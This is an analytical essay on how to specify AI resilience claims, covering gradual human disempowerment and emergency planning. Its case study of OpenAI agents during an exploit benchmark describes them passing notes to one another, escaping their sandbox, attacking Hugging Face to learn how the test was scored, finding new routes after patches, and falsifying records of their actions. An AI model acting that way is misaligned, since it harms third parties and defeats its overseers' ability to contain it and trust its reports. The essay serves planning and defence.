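The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, lists "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Here the system to protect is the AI system itself. A hospital's diagnostic model would be resilient in this sense if it kept working when an attacker fed it doctored scans.

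Zaremba and the experts in the Elon survey use the other sense, in which people and their institutions must keep functioning as AI spreads. The hospital would be resilient in this sense if its doctors could still diagnose patients when the model was wrong or unavailable.

A model's resilience can weaken the resilience of the organization that relies on it. If a model that reads scans never fails, the hospital using it may stop training doctors to read scans without it. A developer's evidence that its model is robust therefore doesn't show that its customers could cope without the model. An AI system that withstands every attempt to interrupt it could also be resilient in a way nobody should want, since the people responsible for it might need to switch it off. Writing "resilience of the model to attack" or "resilience of the hospital to the model's failure" makes clear which kind of resilience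 is meant.

### A payment network, a parliament and patients

The four decisions differ for infrastructure, institutions and human agency. The entries below are illustrations, and someone who knew a particular case would improve on them.

| | Infrastructure: a card payment network | Institution: a national parliament | Human agency: patients' say in their treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | The operator, its links to banks, the staff who repair it | Members, their staff, elections, rules of procedure | Patients, their doctors, medical records, the complaints process |
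| Needed from outside | Electricity, cloud computing, telecoms | Courts, a free press, independent advice | The supplier of diagnostic software, the medical regulator |
| Function | Shoppers can pay and sellers get the money | Elected representatives make and change the law | Patients can understand, refuse and correct decisions about their care |
| What may change | Hardware, software, owner | Members, parties, ways of drafting bills | Who or what suggests the diagnosis |
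| What would end it | Payments stop and nobody can restore them | Members can no longer reject or rewrite bills, or elections no longer affect the law | Patients can no longer get anyone to explain or change a decision |
| What to observe | Share of payments completed, hours needed to restore service | Bills that members amend or defeat, changes in the law after a change of government | Challenges that lead to a real review, and reviews that change the decision |

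Infrastructure comes closest to a system that one can judge by its output. Few shoppers care what kind of cable carries their payment, and rules that require banks to name their important services similarly focus on output. Cumming and colleagues accept that when function matters most, as with a water supply, the components and relationships to track are the ones that affect it. For a payment network, these include the staff's ability to repair it, which could disappear years before an outage exposed the loss.

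A parliament's resilience depends more on its relationships than on how many laws it passes. Passing twice as many laws because members had stopped reading them would not make it more resilient.

Agency is harder to observe because it is a relationship between people and decisions, with no building or budget. It can also be considered at any scale, from one patient to everybody. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. The ability to reset goals distinguishes delegation from loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. A patient who lets software choose a dose keeps her agency, in the table's sense, if she can still have someone change it.

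The same distinction appears in research on individual users of AI chatbots. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), deferring to an AI system disempowers people only when it has further effects, such as distorting their picture of reality or leading them to value judgments that are not really their own. So counting how often people follow AI advice is not enough to measure their agency.

### How people could lose influence over systems that still work

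Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, applied this kind of concern to whole societies. They argued that people could lose control of their economies, states and cultures permanently without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
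2. People keep these systems on course partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people because they depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in others.
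6. If the losses are large and happen together, people may no longer be able to command resources or affect what happens to them.

The economy is the clearest example of this mechanism. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP), and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour. Businesses largely produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because businesses need their work. If AI does the work instead, people lose the wages that let them influence what businesses produce.

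Competition pushes in this direction, because a company that insists on close human oversight may be slower than rivals that don't. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens because they need them less. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might also become less responsive. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for guidance on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. AI could also help the police prevent protests.

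Culture has depended on people to spread it. An ideology that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could be. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on among themselves, that limit weakens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a smaller share of influence. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which can now produce more elaborate art and distribute it more widely, yet are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

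A test of output would miss relative disempowerment, in which GDP grows, crime falls and public services improve. A list of components would miss it too, because parliaments, courts and companies all still exist. But the relationship in which these institutions needed people and had to respond to them is gone.

This argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels, not on measurements of something already happening. Rentier states suggest that a government can become less responsive when it needs its citizens less, but they don't show how often that happens or whether AI revenue would have the same effect as oil.

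### Would the owners stay in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique that its writer calls very rough, accepts that wages may disappear but expects people to keep owning capital. AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. The critique expects economic power to become much more concentrated, but a few people holding most of it is different from all of humanity losing it.

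The replies in *Also very rough response*, some of them from people who worked on the original paper, question how secure ownership would be. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them. A pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry, whereas someone who can still work will eat even if she loses her savings. People can also keep formal control without having real influence. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how it does so or where the money goes.

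Another participant answered that British kings did not give up their power peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up powers with those examples in mind. On that reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. The same participant thought persuasion had also played a part, though a smaller one, because kings and aristocrats read writers who argued for giving power to the people.

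For the purpose of specifying a resilience claim, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Whether a few owners stay in control matters if the beneficiaries are "humanity", but if they are the citizens of a country, both sides describe a future in which most of those citizens could lose their influence.

The critic also thinks that the danger mostly disappears if AI systems reliably do what people intend, because the leaders of a few powerful states and companies could ask truthful AI what was happening and agree to stop it. The critic guesses that the disempowerment of everybody despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

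The reply is that calling AI systems "aligned" requires saying whom or what they are aligned with. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may come to approve whatever the systems produce. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship. The critic then asked why officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. A government that wanted to settle this for itself would have to write down who is allowed to change those goals and check that they are able to.

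### Is handing over control a loss?

The critic's most basic disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about value. The critic argues that people are often selfish and incompetent and that well-aligned AI could make better decisions for them, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake.

More facts about AI would not fully resolve this, because the two sides have different functions in mind. For the patients in the table, one possible function is good treatment, which handing the decision to software protects if software chooses treatments better than doctors do. Another is patients' ability to understand, refuse and correct decisions, which the same handover could destroy even as survival rates rise. A plan can include both functions, but it should list them separately so that success in one doesn't hide failure in the other.

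Keeping the second function also makes practical sense, even for someone who cares only about results. Trusting the software might be a mistake, and patients who can challenge a decision give the hospital a way to find out.

### Would people fight back?

The critics so far have mostly asked what owners, leaders and AI systems would do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out what everyone else would do. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas real societies notice change, argue about it and organise.

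His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the rural machine-breaking of the early 1830s, and recent union action in creative industries over the use of AI. The workers AI displaces are now often highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects different paths in different places, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. He therefore thinks a single global slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

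This is a good objection to treating the scenario as a forecast, but a weaker reason to think that people would keep their influence. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of the early machine-breakers was often short-lived, and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. His examples do support adding people's ability to organise to the list of relationships that a plan should protect.

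Voting raises a similar question. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes holding AI agents legally liable through special corporations. It responds to the fear that these corporations would come to own much of the economy partly by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that formal authority could outlast effective influence. The right to vote is a component of a democracy, and the effect of votes on policy is a relationship, so the fact that people can still vote is not enough to show that their votes still affect policy.

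A further objection concerns the starting point. According to *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, the argument depends on today's systems serving people well enough for people's corrective feedback to work, and a wrong estimate of how well they do so would affect everything that follows. Kulveit and colleagues say only that the systems are "fairly aligned", not that they satisfy everyone. This matters for a specification because groups that officials already ignore, such as the Aboriginal communities whose interests the Australian catchment deliberations sidelined, have little influence to lose. A plan to preserve agency at its present level would also preserve their exclusion.

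### Noticing the loss in time

People need to be able to see a gradual problem if they are to put it off until it begins and they understand it better, as the critic suggests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control might go undetected until people have given up their authority, and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Without a definition, observers could disagree about whether it had begun.

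Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND and the mathematician Alvin Moon identified three ways AI could erode agency, which Boudreaux describes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. Organisations can automate people out of a decision, AI systems can in effect become members of the group that decides, or AI can control the agenda by shaping which options people see. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad an AI system's authority has become.

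Override rates alone are not enough, because an AI system can also control the agenda. A parliamentary committee might receive 200 proposals and use an AI system to reduce them to four. The members could debate for a week and override the system's top recommendation half the time, yet never learn what was in the other 196 proposals. Staff could check the system's selection by making their own shortlist for a few bills each year, without its help, and comparing the two.

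Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for whole societies, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount those systems spend without supervision. In Cumming and colleagues' terms, these are closer to pressures on agency than to agency itself. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how far democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, which is much closer to what people want to protect but probably much harder to measure.

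### Mistakes in naming the system

A writer can make all four decisions and still protect the wrong thing, most easily by naming a proxy in place of the system. Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation who contributed to Imagining the Digital Future's *Cultivating Human Agency*, describes workers who let AI write their emails, then their reports, then the reasons for their decisions, until their job is to click "approve". They look resilient "because the outputs keep flowing". An employer who had named "productivity" as the system to protect would see only success. The same can happen with better proxies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand the law, but a government could write short, clear laws that voters had no influence over.

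Another mistake is to draw the boundary so that it hides outside support. Suppose a plan calls household incomes resilient to automation because the government will pay everyone a basic income. The claim may hold if we look only at the household, but the income now depends on the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem elsewhere, because a state that pays its citizens' living costs and no longer needs their taxes gains leverage over them. The plan may still be good, but it should list the state among the things households need from outside, and say what would keep the payments coming if the government wanted to stop them.

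A function can also be so broad that nothing would count as failure, as in "Society adapts to AI." Rehn remarks that humans adapt to anything, often by no longer thinking about it. Planners can avoid this problem by describing a specific future in which the system has failed and checking whether the stated function rules it out. "Patients can get a person to review a decision about their treatment, and the review can change it" rules out a hospital where the complaints office is open every day but no complaint has ever changed anything.

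## Naming the disturbance

In the template, D stands for the disturbance and m for its size. Some plans fill in D with "AI misuse", which is a source of disturbances, and others with "cyberattacks", which are what the protected system has to cope with. A complete claim needs both the source of the disturbance and the form in which it reaches the system.

AI disturbances have at least five sources: misuse, misalignment, displacement, accidents and loss of service. In an accident, an AI system or its operator makes a mistake, as when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes a company's records. People can also lose an AI service they rely on because it fails or its supplier withdraws it.

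The common forms of disturbance are intrusion into computers, false information, lost income and outages. Each form can have several sources, and a single source can produce more than one form. For example, a shopkeeper may be unable to pay her rent because a fraudster with a cloned voice emptied her account, because her accounting software paid the wrong supplier, or because her customers switched to an AI service. An emergency loan would help in all three cases, but the police could help only in the first.

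SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two incidents from 2026 involving hostile code in software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download. In one, self-spreading malware compromised more than 170 packages. In the other, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package while trying to complete a test, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A programmer who installed either kind of package needed to remove the hostile code from their computer, whatever its source.

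### What Hugging Face met

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. It did not know which model the agents were using. It suggested two possibilities, both of which assumed misuse: a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated, or an open model with no restrictions.

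Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The next day, 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* pointed out that Hugging Face had given the victim's view and OpenAI added what the victim couldn't know.

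OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It had been giving its agents ExploitGym, a test of whether they can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. It meant the agents to work separately and without access to the internet. The trouble developed over two months:

1. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Some of them used a weakness in that service to reach the internet.
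2. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
3. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the package service. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.
4. On 8 July agents found another way out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, using login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in the platform's own software.
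5. On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network, and the next day it connected this with Hugging Face.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

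The investigators differ somewhat on what the agents were after. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's belief that the agent was trying to cheat on the test and thought the platform might hold the solutions. OpenAI's explanation is similar. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that the agents could already work out the answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

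Misalignment best describes the source, because the agents were pursuing ways to cheat that OpenAI had not intended. "Accident" fits less well, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. But human mistakes made the misalignment more dangerous. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

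The evidence about motives has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not question the main model involved. To read more than a thousand very long records, they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. There is better evidence of what happened to Hugging Face because the company had its own logs. Later coverage has not changed this account much, and Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), published on 5 November, still relied on the August reports.

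The same agents also caused other kinds of disturbance. The failure of the package service on 4 July was an outage at OpenAI. Agents also falsified records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, though only in small ways, so investigators had to deal with false information. A company that had prepared for "misaligned AI" only by strengthening its defences against intrusion would have been ready for intrusion but not for the outage or the false records.

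### Size, speed, duration, spread and reaction

Knowing a disturbance's source and form is not enough to judge whether a system would survive it. "Intrusion by AI agents", for example, could mean one agent guessing passwords for an hour. Specifying the disturbance takes five more details, which the Hugging Face incident illustrates.

Size can refer to the force of the attack or to its effect. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts roughly 17,600 actions by the attacker. About 700 agents took part and ran commands on 41 of the platform's servers. The numbers of actions and agents measure force, while the number of servers measures how far the system moved from its normal state. The same 17,600 actions might have reached no servers without those flaws in the platform's software. As with rainfall and phosphorus in the lake, a planner who writes "up to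 size m" has to choose one measure and keep to it.

The speed of a disturbance determines which responses are possible. In under 13 hours over a weekend, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrative control across several. A security team that waited until Monday morning to review its alerts would have been too late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

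How long an attack lasted depends on which event counts as its start. According to noze, the attacker first acted on 9 July and last acted on 13 July, about four and a half days later. According to OpenAI, the break-in itself lasted from 11 to 13 July. Someone estimating how many shifts of staff a hospital would need to fight off a similar attack could get very different answers from these two accounts.

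Jackson compares AI incidents to fires, which can start small and spread, like an untended campfire in a dry forest, or start big, like a burning factory. Spread matters because organisations rely on the same people and supplies in an emergency. Hugging Face, for example, called in outside specialists to help investigate. If 200 hospitals suffered the same attack on the same day, most of them probably could not get such help. So even if each hospital could recover from an attack on it alone, they might not all recover from a simultaneous one.

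The last detail is whether the source reacts to defences. A storm doesn't change course because a town has built a wall, but OpenAI's agents found a new way to the internet within three days of the first repairs. This could have happened without any agent knowing about the repairs, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and only a few needed to find another weakness.

When the source of a disturbance can react, it helps to describe the attacker's capabilities rather than list its moves. A complete entry for D and m might read: "Intrusion by up to 700 cooperating AI agents, from any source, for five days, against one organisation at a time, with the agents trying new routes as staff close old ones." A security team could rehearse against that. If the entry listed only the methods used in July 2026, the organisation could close those gaps and meet the claim while remaining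 easy to break into.

### Which defences depend on the source

The table shows how five defences would work against the five sources. The entries are judgments about how each defence operates, not the results of tests.

| Defence | Misuse | Accident | Misalignment | Displacement | Loss of an AI service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching software | Helps if the attacker needs the flaw | Helps if the flaw contributes to the mistake | Helps if the AI system needs the flaw | No effect | Helps only if the flaw would cause the failure |
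| Limits on who may use a model | Help if attackers have no substitute | Can keep careless users away | Little effect on a developer's own tests | Little effect, unless they slow adoption | Can cause the loss |
| Criminal penalties | Deter some people | Can make operators more careful | Act on developers, not on the AI system | No effect where the change is lawful | Little effect |
| Income support | Helps victims who lose income | Helps victims who lose income | Helps victims who lose income | Replaces income, but not a role | Helps people who lose pay during an outage |
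| Human power to override | Helps if the defender controls the misused system | Helps if somebody notices in time | Helps if the AI system can't get round it | Can keep a role for some staff | Helps only if people can still do the work |

Patching and income support depend more on the form of a disturbance than on its cause. Once a flaw is patched, neither a criminal nor a misaligned agent can exploit it, and a family that has lost its income can use a payment to buy food whatever caused the loss. By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents were responsible.

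Limits on who may use a model are aimed at misuse, but they would not have prevented this attack, because the main model was an internal prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. They also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf described the same problem at the Slush conference in Helsinki. Hugging Face instead ran an open model on its own computers and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would normally take days. The company recommended that defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves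 before they need it, but it did not conclude that safeguards are a bad idea.

Bernardi and colleagues note that the crucial effect of criminal penalties comes before any harm, when they discourage somebody from trying to cause it. This works only if whoever might cause the harm can be deterred. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which was sensible when a criminal might have been responsible. The threat of prosecution could make a developer test its models more carefully, but it would not deter the models themselves. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* adds that an agent able to pay for its own computing and copy itself would leave no operator to punish, though it stresses that the July agents were not of this kind.

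The power to override an AI system belongs to whoever runs it, who may not be the party it harms. Hugging Face could cut the agents off from its own network but could not switch them off. OpenAI could have switched them off on 27 June or earlier, but the people with that power did not yet understand what the agents were doing. Anyone who claims that "humans can always override the system" should therefore specify who would do it and what information would prompt them to.

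Using this power can also create a disturbance. On 25 July OpenAI stopped running the internal model altogether. Few people relied on it, so the disruption was small. If thousands of hospitals had relied on the misaligned model, stopping it would have caused a sudden loss of an AI service. The hospitals' plans for an outage would have affected how quickly the developer felt able to act.

Some defences reduce misalignment at its source. OpenAI reports that giving its agents the instructions and software that its customers' versions use could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. But this finding comes from the company's own preliminary experiments, and such instructions would not stop a criminal who runs a different model without them.

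In general, the closer a defence is to the target, the less it depends on the source. This favours defences near the target when nobody knows what the next source will be. Their drawback is that every target needs its own. Hugging Face protected only itself when it repaired its software, whereas OpenAI protected everybody from the model by locking away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

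Money can reduce this drawback. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), OpenAI promised in September to subsidise security tools, training and technical support for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. If the tools work, a small bank should better withstand intrusion by criminals and misaligned agents. But the bank would also come to depend on an AI service it could lose, and its clerks would be no better protected against displacement.

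### From a scenario to a number

Emergency planners have a method for turning a described disturbance into something they can prepare for. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster preparedness in the United States, has a process called Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment. It has three steps:

1. List the threats and hazards that could affect the community.
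2. Turn each one into a specific scenario, with a place, a time and a size, and estimate its impacts, such as how many people would need shelter.
3. Set a target for each capability, saying what the community should be able to do, for how many people and how quickly.

Suppose a town estimates that a severe flood would drive 6,000 people from their homes and that one in ten would need a public shelter. Its target might be to shelter 600 people within 12 hours and house them for up to two weeks. If it also estimates that an earthquake would leave 900 people needing shelter, it can raise the target to 900 and prepare for both. The number of beds depends on the form of the disturbance, which is people losing their homes, and not on its source, which could be a flood or an earthquake. The town can then count its beds and see how many more it needs.

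The method suits some AI disturbances well. Take an invented region in which 12 hospitals rely on one AI service to read medical scans, and suppose the service stops for three days. The hospitals together produce 1,800 scans a day, of which a third are urgent. If a radiologist can read 50 scans a day without the service, the region needs

(1,800 ÷ 3) ÷ 50 = 12 radiologists

A capability target could then be: "Within four hours of losing the service, have 12 radiologists reading urgent scans, and keep this up for three days." The same target applies whether the supplier goes bankrupt, criminals attack it, or its staff switch off a model that is behaving dangerously.

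Intrusion is harder to convert, because the impact depends on what the intruder does once inside. Planners can still choose an effect and start from there. In the earlier example of a rural hospital, planners assumed that ransomware had locked half the computers, which left only the question of how long the staff could go without patient records.

### Pressure that does not stop

The region may not always have the 12 radiologists it needs to meet the target. Suppose it has 20 today and loses two a year, because the hospitals see no reason to replace people whose work the AI service does. After *t* years it has 20 − 2*t*, so it meets the target for four years and misses it in the fifth, when ten remain. An outage that the region could have handled in the second year would then leave urgent scans unread, even though no single departure looked like an emergency.

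The displacement of staff, like the buildup of phosphorus in farm soil, is a slow pressure that reduces the size of the sudden shock the system can take. A claim about resilience to an outage is therefore incomplete unless it also names the loss of staff or covers a period too short for that loss to matter.

Recovery means different things in the two cases. After the outage, the service returns, the staff clear the backlog, and the region can measure its recovery in days. Displacement does not end this way, because the AI service keeps reading the scans. Waiting will not bring the radiologists back, and training new ones takes years. Recovery would mean that the region again has enough people who can read scans, perhaps because it pays some of them to keep practising without AI.

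For a radiologist who has lost her job, recovery could mean her former income, work of similar standing, or a continued say in how hospitals treat patients. Bernardi and colleagues point out that compensation could even exceed what displaced workers used to earn. That would still not give them back their role. Planners who promise to help displaced workers "recover" should specify which of these they mean, and the answer may depend on how easily the workers can retrain.

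Disturbances from the same source can be fast or slow. Job displacement is usually gradual, but an agency that dismisses all its translators in one afternoon gives them a shock. A fraudster who takes a few pounds a month from thousands of accounts applies a slow pressure. The speed affects what kind of help is useful. Three months of income support could get a worker through an outage, but it would only postpone the difficulty for someone whose occupation is disappearing.

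Even after a shock, returning to the previous state can be the wrong goal if the source of the shock reacts. OpenAI restored its package service within days of the failure on 4 July and fixed the known weaknesses, but agents soon got through it by another route. The recovery was a success by the usual measure, speed, but OpenAI needed a service that the agents could not misuse. After 20 July it removed the service from that research environment.

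### Planning for loss of control

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani et al., 2025) applies emergency planning to the AI scenarios that are hardest to describe, those in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. It examines how developers and governments would detect such an incident, warn people with the authority to act, and contain the system.

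The Hugging Face incident gives a rough timing for each of these tasks. Agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them came on 19 July, so effective detection took 11 days. Warnings were communicated poorly. One internal team had seen agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the package service failure in July did not grasp how important this was. Containment began within a day of the alert, although OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the model on 29 July.

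A developer could turn these into capability targets. It might aim to alert a person within an hour of an agent reaching a forbidden network, to get the warning within two hours to somebody who can stop the test, and to shut down every copy of the model within a day. These numbers are invented, and a developer might have good reasons to choose others. It could then run a drill to find out whether it meets its targets.

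Governments are in a worse position, because "loss of control" identifies the source of a disturbance but not its form. While a flood scenario includes the number of people who need beds, a loss-of-control scenario often doesn't specify how many copies of the AI system are running, which other systems they can reach, whether they resist being shut down, or what people have lost. Planners can choose a form themselves, such as intrusions at 50 hospitals in the same week by agents that keep changing their methods. They can then estimate how many patients would need treatment elsewhere and set a target for providing it.

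Choosing a size for such a scenario is still largely guesswork because planners have very few cases of AI agents attacking on their own, whereas they have many decades of records for floods. The July intrusion is a poor guide to the worst that could happen, since OpenAI expects future attacks by groups of agents to be more sophisticated. A planner who uses it to set m should state that they are preparing for the largest attack so far.

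The method fails for the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. FEMA's targets for emergency response measure time from the start of the incident, as in "within 12 hours". If people lose influence over their institutions a little each year, planners have no agreed starting point. They would have to decide beforehand how much loss counts as an incident.

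## Naming who benefits, who pays and who decides

In the template, G stands for the people for whom a function is kept up. Keeping it up may burden other people, and others again may decide who belongs to G. In the invented region whose 12 hospitals rely on one AI service to read scans, the health board wants radiologists to be ready for an outage, so it has them spend one day a week reading scans without AI. The beneficiaries, chosen by the board, are patients who need an urgent scan during an outage. The people burdened include patients who wait longer for routine scans because the radiologists work more slowly that day.

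Suppose the board reports that the scheme costs $2 million a year and prevents $5 million of harm in an average year. The net gain of $3 million would be the same if rural patients waited longer to make city patients safer, or the other way round. It would also be the same whether or not the board had asked either group. To show all three roles, a claim needs a second sentence after the template:

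> Group **P** bears the cost of protecting **G**, and **C** chose **G**, **q** and **D**.

Making something more resilient can take people's money or time, or expose them to a greater risk of harm. Sometimes the same person benefits, pays and decides, as when a homeowner buys a smoke alarm for her own bedroom. That is rare for public services, and rarer for AI models with millions of users.

### The same loss to two households

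A total in dollars counts every dollar the same, whoever loses it. Economists who want to allow for differences in wealth use a utility function, which converts a household's consumption into a measure of its well-being. A common choice is the natural logarithm, written ln. On this scale, losing half its consumption is as bad for a rich household as for a poor one.

Suppose one household consumes 100 a week and another consumes 20, and each loses 10:

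- Richer household: ln 100 − ln 90 = 0.105
- Poorer household: ln 20 − ln 10 = 0.693

The loss is about 6.6 times as bad for the poorer household, although each loss adds the same 10 to the total.

The harm from a loss also depends on how many people share it. If ten households that consume 20 each lose 1, their combined loss of well-being is 10 × (ln 20 − ln 19) = 0.513. If one of them loses the whole 10, the combined loss is 0.693. Spreading the loss, roughly as insurance does, makes it about a quarter less harmful.

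Choosing the logarithm is a value judgment. Economists express such judgments as the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. The logarithm has an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 1.5, the loss to the poorer household is about 17 times as bad as the loss to the richer one. With an elasticity of 0, a dollar matters equally to everyone, so the two losses are equally bad. A planner who adds up dollars is therefore also making a value judgment, perhaps without noticing.

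### From lost assets to lost well-being

Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues (2017), in *Unbreakable*, used this idea to measure the harm from natural disasters for the World Bank, with an elasticity of 1.5. They defined a quantity they call socioeconomic resilience:

socioeconomic resilience = asset losses ÷ well-being losses

Asset losses are the value of the buildings, equipment and other property that a disaster destroys or damages. Well-being losses are the fall in a country's consumption that would do the same harm as the disaster if the whole population shared it perfectly. At a resilience of 50 per cent, $1 of lost assets does as much harm as a perfectly shared $2 fall in consumption. This kind of resilience measures how well people cope with a given loss, so it is not resilience in Holling's sense.

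The 2005 floods in Mumbai show how the calculation works:

1. The floods caused asset losses of 35 billion rupees.
2. People who lose assets also lose income until they can rebuild. Savings, insurance and aid replace some of it. In Mumbai few people had insurance, and government aid came to about 10 per cent of what households had lost. Hallegatte and colleagues put the resulting loss of consumption at 39 billion rupees.
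3. Poor households were 71 per cent more likely than the average household to be in the flooded areas. Relative to their wealth, they also lost about 60 per cent more than other flooded households.
4. After allowing for who lost what, the harm equalled a perfectly shared loss of about 60 billion rupees.

This gives the city a resilience of 57 per cent. Cutting the rebuilding time by a third would have raised that figure and reduced the loss of well-being by an estimated 3.6 per cent, even if no more buildings had been saved.

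Hallegatte and colleagues then estimated the average yearly losses from floods, windstorms, earthquakes and tsunamis in 117 countries. Asset losses came to $327 billion and well-being losses to $520 billion, about 60 per cent more. Resilience ranged from 25 per cent in Guatemala to 81 per cent in Denmark. The poorest fifth of people in each country suffered only 11 per cent of the asset losses, because they own so little, but 47 per cent of the well-being losses.

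The choice of measure can reverse a decision. Hallegatte and colleagues compared two ways to cut the number of people exposed to these hazards by 5 per cent.

| Whom the measure protects | Asset losses avoided per year | Well-being losses avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| People in the poorest fifth of each country | $7 billion | $40 billion |
| People in the other four-fifths | $19 billion | $22 billion |

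An agency trying to save as much property as possible would protect the richer group, even though protecting the poorer group would prevent more harm. Similarly, a bank that measures its success against AI-assisted fraud by the total amount of money it saves has a reason to guard its largest accounts first, though a smaller theft may do more harm to a customer with no other savings. An insurer still needs the unweighted total to work out how much it may have to pay.

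The estimates exclude droughts, deaths and injuries, and many small island countries. They cover only sudden events, so the method would need changes to apply to a slow pressure such as displacement. The method also measures consumption, so it would record no loss for a radiologist who kept her income but lost her role.

### Who got richer after American disasters

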